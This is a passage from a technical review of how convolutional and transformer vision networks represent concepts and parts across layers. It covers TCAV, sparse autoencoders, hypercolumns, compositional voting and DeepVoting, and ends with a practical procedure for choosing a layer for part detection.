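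A TCAV score for one concept can partly reflect another concept that often appears with it. Nicolson and colleagues trained networks on artificial images of coloured shapes. In one version of the dataset, only triangles could be red. The CAV for "red" then pointed partly towards "triangle", and the class "striped triangles" got a high TCAV score for red, although the class's definition didn't involve colour. The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably wasn't relying on red.

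Larger changes to a layer give stronger evidence that the network uses a pattern than the tiny steps in TCAV do. In VGG-16's first fully connected layer, Gu and Tresp found the neuron most often active for each ImageNet class and raised its response to 1.5 times the layer's highest. The probability of the correct class rose by only about 0.000001 on average. When they instead kept the neurons most associated with the class and set the others to zero, the probability rose by 0.19. Keeping the same number of randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. This shows that the network uses the combined pattern, but the experiment tested only whole classes. Testing parts such as wheels or ears would require changing a convolutional layer's responses at the positions where the part appears.

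### Do concept vectors agree between layers?

A probe can detect a concept equally well at two layers where the concept appears to have opposite effects on the output. In Nicolson and colleagues' artificial images, probes recognised shapes with more than 93 per cent accuracy at every layer tested. But for the class "solid red squares", crosses appeared, based on TCAV scores, to raise the class score at one layer and lower it at the next.

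They found a similar problem in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Probes for stripes were more than 96 per cent accurate at every layer tested, but only the penultimate layer gave clear evidence that stripes supported the classes "tiger" and "leopard". Anyone who tested only an earlier layer would have concluded that the network wasn't sensitive to stripes for these classes.

To see how common such disagreements are, Nicolson and colleagues computed a consistency score for each pair of concept and class:

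|2(*p* − 0.5)|

Here *p* is the share of layers whose TCAV score is higher than that of random vectors, counting only layers with significant scores. The result is 1 if all these layers agree, 0.5 if three out of four agree, and 0 if they are evenly split.

| Images | Mean consistency | Pairs at 0.5 or below | Pairs at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | 0.841 | 23% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet (6 classes, 16 concepts) | 0.868 | 14% | 2.1% |

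The direction of the effect is usually the same across layers, but exceptions are common enough that it isn't safe to draw a conclusion from one layer. Nicolson and colleagues recommend computing concept activation vectors (CAVs) at several layers.

They also tested a much stricter kind of agreement, in which adding one CAV to the earlier layer's responses must change the later layer's responses by exactly the other CAV, for every image. A nonlinearity that sets negative sums to zero is enough to prevent this. If a filter's sum is 1, adding 2 raises its response from 1 to 3, but if the sum is −3, the response stays at zero. The same change to the earlier layer therefore affects the later layer differently in different images.

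Nicolson and colleagues prove that adding concept activation vectors (CAVs) at two different layers can have exactly the same effect only if the layers between them compute a linear function, or a linear function plus a periodic one whose period is the first CAV. In ResNet-50, they searched directly for a matching vector for stripes and didn't find one. The ordinary CAVs agreed better than random vectors did, so the layers probably represent related aspects of stripes. A rise in a probe's score from one layer to the next may therefore reflect a change in which aspect of stripes the probe detects, as well as a clearer representation of stripes.

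### Finding features without labels

Sparse autoencoders avoid the need to choose concepts in advance. They describe each feature vector **x** as a sum of a few learned directions:

**x** ≈ **b** + Σᵢ *f*ᵢ(**x**) **d**ᵢ

Here **b** is a constant, **d**ᵢ is the direction of feature *i*, and *f*ᵢ(**x**) is how strongly that feature is active. Training minimises the error in reconstructing **x** while keeping most features at zero. There are usually several times as many features as filters. K-means assigns each vector to a single cluster, but a sparse autoencoder could describe the same vector as a combination of "wheel" and "red".

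In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers of InceptionV1, also called GoogLeNet. Earlier researchers had found filters that detect curves at various angles, but had found none for some of the angles in between. The autoencoder found features for several of those angles. It also split a filter that responded to curves in two very different directions into one feature for each direction and a third that still combined them. The third became weaker when Gorton required that fewer features be active. Counting single filters can therefore miss concepts even in early layers, although her results are selected examples.

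Bozoukov (2025), in *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders*, continued with five later layers of the same network, mixed4a to mixed4e. He focused on animal features and described a progression from animals or their parts in specific positions, through more general parts, to specific animals. In one example, mixed4b features for animals facing left and right feed into a mixed4c feature for animal faces, which contributes to mixed4d features for fluffy white dogs and dogs' legs.

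All five layers have a 14 × 14 grid, so a coarser grid can't explain this progression. In the example, parts also appear in two successive layers, faces before legs, and have no single peak.

*VisualScratchpad* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to examine six of the 24 layers in a CLIP model's transformer image encoder. It found colours and simple textures in early layers, objects in middle layers and scenes in late layers, and notes that earlier work found the same progression. This supports the general order from colours to objects without relying on a fixed list of annotated concepts.

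But people still have to name the features, usually by looking at the image patches that activate them most strongly. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that these patches can mislead when a feature depends on information spread across the image. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) found that a feature for an object can also fire on unrelated patches with similar low-level properties. On the paper's measure of how consistently a feature represents one concept, one layer of a model for images and text scored 0.492 for images and 0.869 for text.

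The number of features also affects how finely the autoencoder divides concepts. Klotz and colleagues note that "striped belly" may split into a feature for stripes and another for bellies, and neither alone matches the label well. They therefore match each label to a small group of features. Suppose 100 images show a striped belly. One feature fires on 60 of them and on 10 images without one. A second fires on 30 of the remaining 40 and on 5 different images without one. Together they fire on 90 of the 100, with 15 false positives.

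A larger number of features also makes a good match by chance more likely. Klotz and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same size. In their tests on CLIP and DINOv2, larger autoencoders matched the labels better but tended to respond less reliably when a single attribute changed, so the researchers recommend a moderate size.

Layers are difficult to compare by counting features when the ratio of features to filters differs between them. Gorton used twice as many features as filters at the first layer she studied but eight times as many at the last two, so the later layers would probably yield more concepts even if they didn't represent more. Bozoukov used 16 times as many at every layer, which makes his layers easier to compare, but he describes examples rather than counting how many features respond to parts, objects or colours.

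## Is it better to combine layers than to choose one?

Choosing the better of pool4 and pool5 for each car keypoint in the 2015 comparison would raise the mAP from 0.47, for pool5 alone, to about 0.50. Switching between layers therefore gains little on average, though it would help with exceptions such as the cat's eye, which AlexNet detected twice as well at layer 2 as at layer 5. Combining the responses of several layers at the same spot gains more, as does combining many small detectors within one layer.

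### Stacking layers into a hypercolumn

A late layer's responses can indicate that an image contains a horse, but only roughly where its legs are. Adding an early layer's responses helps because they can locate a vertical bar precisely, even though they can't distinguish a horse's leg from a tree trunk. *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization* (Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues, 2014) therefore describes each pixel by a *hypercolumn*, a list of the responses of several layers above that pixel.

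"Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization" crops a detected object, resizes the crop and runs it through the network. It then resizes the feature maps of the chosen layers to a common 50 × 50 grid by interpolation. The second fully connected layer, fc7, has no grid, so every position gets the same values from it. With pool2, conv4 and fc7 of an AlexNet-type network, the hypercolumn at each position has 256 + 384 + 4,096 = 4,736 numbers.

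A linear classifier for each part then scores every position. The score is a sum with one term per layer:

score = **w**₁ · **f**₁ + **w**₂ · **f**₂ + **w**₃ · **f**₃ + *b*

Here **f**ⱼ is the list of responses from layer *j*, **w**ⱼ holds the weights for that layer, and *b* is a constant. Suppose pool2 contributes 2 wherever there is a vertical bar, conv4 contributes 2 anywhere on or near the horse, fc7 contributes nothing and *b* is −3. The score is 1 on the horse's leg, but −1 on a distant tree trunk and −1 on the horse's flank. Neither layer alone could pick out the leg. Since each part has its own weights, the weights on early layers can also be larger for small parts than for large ones.

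If the values from fc7 are the same everywhere, they can't separate a head from a leg. Hariharan and colleagues solve this by training a separate classifier for each cell of a coarse grid, such as 10 × 10, and interpolating between them. Fc7 can then contribute information such as where the head of a standing person usually is.

They tested part labelling on people and six kinds of animal, using the PASCAL-Part annotations merged into a few large parts, such as head, torso and legs. The table gives the AP in per cent. A detection was correct if its IoU with the object was at least 0.5, where only pixels with the right part label counted as overlap.

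| Features | Person | Horse | Cow | Sheep | Cat | Dog | Bird | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fc7 alone | 21.9 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 38.9 | 19.2 | 8.5 | 15.4 | 19.3 |
| Hypercolumn | 28.5 | 27.8 | 21.5 | 44.9 | 30.3 | 14.2 | 14.2 | 25.9 |

Both versions started from the same outline of each object, so the 6.6-point gain comes entirely from better part labels. But the score counts pixels over the whole animal, so a correct torso raises it much more than a correct tail, and we can't tell which parts improved.

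Combining layers also helps with smaller targets, such as keypoints on people. The mean score over 13 keypoints rose from 10.6 to 17.0 per cent. The score for left wrists rose from 2.8 to 11.5 per cent, and the score for noses from 34.0 to 57.5.

Hariharan and colleagues also used VGG-16 to outline whole objects. Hypercolumns raised its score from 52.6 to 56.5 per cent when an outline needed an IoU of at least 0.5 to count as correct, and from 22.4 to 37.0 per cent when it needed at least 0.7. The extra layers therefore helped much more with drawing precise outlines than with finding objects.

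The baseline in all of these comparisons is fc7, which is a poor choice for locating parts. A classifier on conv5 alone might have closed much of the gap. A better test left out one of the three layers at a time. For outlining objects with the AlexNet-type network, every pair of layers did significantly worse than all three together. A classifier with two layers can give one of them a weight of zero, so a single layer would probably have done no better than a pair that includes it. This is good evidence for combining layers to outline whole objects, but parts may differ.

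### Voting for a part with pool4 clusters

Compositional voting uses only pool4, but it combines evidence from many positions. Wang and colleagues developed it in 2017 to detect vehicle parts behind other objects. It starts with pool4's visual concepts, many of which respond to a piece of a part. For example, if a concept responds to the top of a wheel, the centre of the wheel should lie slightly below it.

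For each visual concept and part, they learn where the concept usually fires relative to the part. They search within 120 pixels of each labelled part for the feature vector closest to the concept's cluster centre, and record its offset from the part. The offsets that occur often make up the area where the concept counts as evidence.

They also compare how close the best feature vector in that area comes to the cluster centre when the part is present and when it is absent. If *r* is this distance, the evidence is

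Λ = log((*F*⁺(*r*) + ε) / (*F*⁻(*r*) + ε))

*F*⁺ and *F*⁻ describe how common each distance is with and without the part, and ε is a small constant that avoids division by zero. The concept then adds a vote at the position where it predicts the part:

vote = 0.3 × Λ + 0.7 × log(*Fr* / *U*)

*Fr* is the frequency of the offset in training, and *U* is a constant. If a distance is six times as common near a wheel as elsewhere, Λ is about 1.79. If the offset's frequency is also twice *U*, the vote is about 1.02, the sum of two terms that round to 0.54 and 0.49. The part's score at each position is the sum of the votes there, with negative votes set to zero.

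Ignoring negative votes helps when something blocks the view. A visible wheel is evidence that a car's front window is nearby, but a wheel that isn't visible may be behind a bush, so its absence shouldn't lower the window's score. Wang and colleagues use 45 visual concepts per part. Reducing that to 20 lowered performance by 3 per cent, and reducing it to 10 lowered performance by 7.8 per cent.

*Deep Voting*, by Zhang and colleagues, turns this procedure into two convolutional layers on top of pool4. The first has 256 filters of size 1 × 1, which replace the clusters. The network sets negative responses to zero, then applies a second layer with 15 × 15 filters, whose weights represent the offsets. Zhang and colleagues train both layers together on the part labels, switching off a random half of the concept responses at each step so that the detector doesn't depend on any one of them.

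### Detecting parts larger than the receptive field

By the earlier estimate, a car's front door is about 164 pixels wide in these images, while a pool4 position covers 100 pixels. The feature vector at the centre of the door may cover little more than a smooth panel, but vectors closer to the edges cover the handle, the hinges and a corner of the window. If they all add votes at the centre of the door, the door's score there can be high even though no single vector covers the whole door.

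The filters in DeepVoting's second layer span 15 positions of pool4, which are 16 pixels apart. By the usual recursion, the layer's receptive field is 100 + 14 × 16 = 324 pixels, wider than pool5's 212. The layer can therefore use evidence from well outside the part. In a side view, for example, a headlight often lies about 64 pixels to one side of a wheel and 48 pixels above it, so finding the headlight helps locate the wheel.

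Widening the filters beyond 11 × 11 helps only a little. With more than 60 per cent of the vehicle hidden, filters of 11 × 11, 15 × 15 and 19 × 19 gave mAPs of 30.6, 31.6 and 31.8 per cent.

VGG-16's fifth block also combines pool4 responses over larger areas, but ImageNet training sets its weights to separate 1,000 classes, whereas Zhang and colleagues train their weights to find parts. Their result shows that pool4 contains enough information to locate large parts when a detector combines several positions, though a single pool4 vector may still match those parts poorly.

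### How well does voting work?

When the vehicle's size was known and nothing blocked it from view, the best single visual concepts reached an mAP of 30.6 per cent across the six vehicles, a supervised linear classifier reached 40.4, and compositional voting reached 59.8. All three use the same pool4 responses, so combining responses from different positions raised the score far more than switching between pool4 and pool5 did for car keypoints.

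The next table compares voting with Faster R-CNN, a network that first proposes regions and then classifies them. For the occlusion tests, Wang and colleagues pasted other objects over the vehicles. No detector was trained on such images or given the vehicle's true size. Scores are mean average precision (mAP) in per cent.

| Detector | Nothing hidden | 20–40% hidden | 40–60% hidden | 60–80% hidden |
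|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional voting | 53.1 | 38.0 | 28.6 | 20.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, Wang and colleagues | 55.5 | 35.0 | 26.2 | 18.0 |
| Faster R-CNN, Zhang and colleagues | 73.6 | 48.3 | 35.0 | 23.0 |
| DeepVoting | 72.0 | 53.7 | 42.6 | 31.6 |
| DeepVoting, trained on whole photographs | 74.0 | 58.0 | 46.9 | 35.2 |

Wang and colleagues' conclusion that voting beats Faster R-CNN under occlusion depends on their version of Faster R-CNN. Zhang and colleagues' version beats the original voting method at every occlusion level. Even against the weaker version, voting's advantage at the heaviest occlusion comes entirely from bicycles, where voting scored 54.3 and Faster R-CNN 37.4. On the other five vehicle types, voting averaged 13.2 and Faster R-CNN 14.2.

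DeepVoting provides stronger evidence. It does about as well as the better Faster R-CNN on unobstructed vehicles and much better on hidden ones. When used alone, its individual concepts have an mAP of 30.4 per cent, not much better than the 28.0 per cent for the K-means clusters, so most of the improvement must come from the later steps. Some of it may come from learning to resize the boxes.

A high score for voting also doesn't show that pool4 represents the part itself. In one example, DeepVoting locates a car's licence plate that is completely hidden behind a bird, mainly by recognising the windscreen above it. This is useful for finding the plate, but no feature vector can represent a plate that isn't visible.

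The same group of methods also works with other convolutional networks. *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) replaced a classifier's fully connected layers with a model built from similar clusters, and found matching clusters in VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ResNeXt. Its selected examples include the top of a bicycle wheel and the side of a school bus, but they don't show how many clusters the networks share.

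### Intermediate layers of large image encoders

The hypercolumn and voting results all concern convolutional networks. Studies from 2025 and 2026 address a similar question for transformers, mostly on tasks other than part detection.

In *Perception Encoder*, Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a 50-layer transformer to match images and videos with their captions, then froze it and tested its layers on several tasks. The last column of the table gives the best layer after further training, which is described below.

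| Task | Best layer | Score at best layer | Score at layer 50 | Best layer after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking objects in video | 32 | 56.8 | 42.8 | 50 |
| Labelling every pixel of a scene | 44 | 41.5 | 38.6 | 49 |
| Estimating depth (error, lower is better) | 39 | 0.249 | 0.309 | 46 |

Tracking peaks early for a reason unrelated to theoretical receptive fields. Bolya and colleagues found that up to layer 32, each image patch draws mostly on nearby patches. From layer 33 onwards, all patches also draw on a few background patches that collect information about the whole image. The tracking test can't use that information because it only compares feature vectors between video frames. The other two tasks train a decoder that can use it.

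The best layer also depends on training. Bolya and colleagues trained the last layer to reproduce the features of layer 41 and to group patches to match outlines from SAM 2.1, a segmentation model. The best layers then moved to or near the end, though the architecture hardly changed. Among other encoders, the 40-layer version of DINOv2 tracked objects best at its last layer. AIMv2, which has 24 layers and learned partly by writing captions, tracked them best at layer 13, where it scored 54.7, compared with 29.3 at its last layer.

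Tasks that combine images with language also favour different layers. Bolya and colleagues connected three layers of their encoder to a language model and trained the combined model further.

| Task | Layer 41 | Layer 47 | Layer 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about documents and charts | 65.5 | 65.9 | 56.6 |
| Writing captions | 112.8 | 115.7 | 116.7 |
| Questions about photographs | 75.4 | 76.6 | 76.5 |
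| Questions about videos | 53.9 | 54.1 | 53.7 |

Going from layer 47 to layer 50 lowers the score on documents and charts by 9.3 points but raises it on captions by 1.0. A plausible reason is that documents require reading small text, while a caption describes the whole image, as in the encoder's original training. If so, the pattern resembles the effect of granularity in convolutional networks, although the receptive field can't explain it.

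Other recent work studies image classification rather than localization. *Layer by layer, module by module* (2026) found that the last layers of vision transformers do worse when new images differ from the training images, while intermediate layers are less affected. The best place to read features within a layer also depended on how much the images differed. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) recommends choosing the layer and the place within it together, which gave substantially larger gains than choosing the layer alone, though a simple fixed choice recovered much of the gain without a search. VGG-16 offers a similar choice between conv5_3 and pool5, which differ only by a pooling step.

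*Vertical Fusion* (2026) argues for combining layers. It describes the layers of vision transformers as fairly uniform and redundant, so picking one leaves out the collective evidence of the rest. It notes that convolutional networks progress more clearly from general patterns to task-specific features. The large differences in Bolya and colleagues' tracking scores don't fit the description of transformer layers as fairly uniform, but tracking depends on precise locations, whereas *Vertical Fusion* is about classification. The two types of network may therefore benefit from combination for different reasons. Convolutional layers have different information about a spot in the image, while transformer layers may provide several noisy estimates of the same thing.

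### How to pick a layer

The first step is to measure the parts at the size the network receives. Shrinking a photograph from 1,200 pixels high to 224 reduces an 80-pixel-wide badge to 15 pixels and a 520-pixel-wide wheel to 97. The range of sizes is worth recording as well as the average, because a layer that suits nearby wheels may do worse on distant ones.

The next step is to list the candidate layers. A good list includes the first pooling stages that cover the parts, which are pool2 for this badge and pool4 for this wheel, and some layers on either side. It also includes late layers, unless the detector marks whole grid cells and the part is much smaller than a cell, as the badge is at pool5. Finally, it includes at least one combination, such as pool3, pool4 and conv5_3 stacked as a hypercolumn.

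For a transformer, the theoretical receptive field doesn't narrow the list of layers to test. Bolya and colleagues saved time in one experiment by testing only every second layer. You could do the same and then test the layers around the best one.

The next step is to divide the annotated photographs into three groups, keeping all parts of the same vehicle together. The first group is for training a detector for each layer, the second for choosing the layer, and the third for reporting the chosen layer's score. The second group should resemble the images the detector will be used on, but *Vertical Fusion* points out that such images are often unavailable in practice. In that case, one can test the candidate layers on several different collections and prefer a layer that does reasonably well on all of them.

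A fair comparison of layers uses the same kind of detector for each and a scoring rule that doesn't favour one receptive field size, for example one that learns the size of the box. It also compares the layers separately for each part, because overall scores can hide differences. In the 2015 car experiment, pool4 and pool5 nearly tied overall but differed clearly, in opposite directions, on wheels and headlights.

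Finally, you can estimate how much each difference between the two layers could be due to the choice of test photographs. To do this, you draw a new set of the same size at random from the third group, allowing repeats, and recompute the difference. After 1,000 draws, you can report the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the differences. If pool5's advantage for headlights ranges from −0.02 to +0.08, for example, it's unclear which layer is better, and you could choose pool4 for its finer grid.
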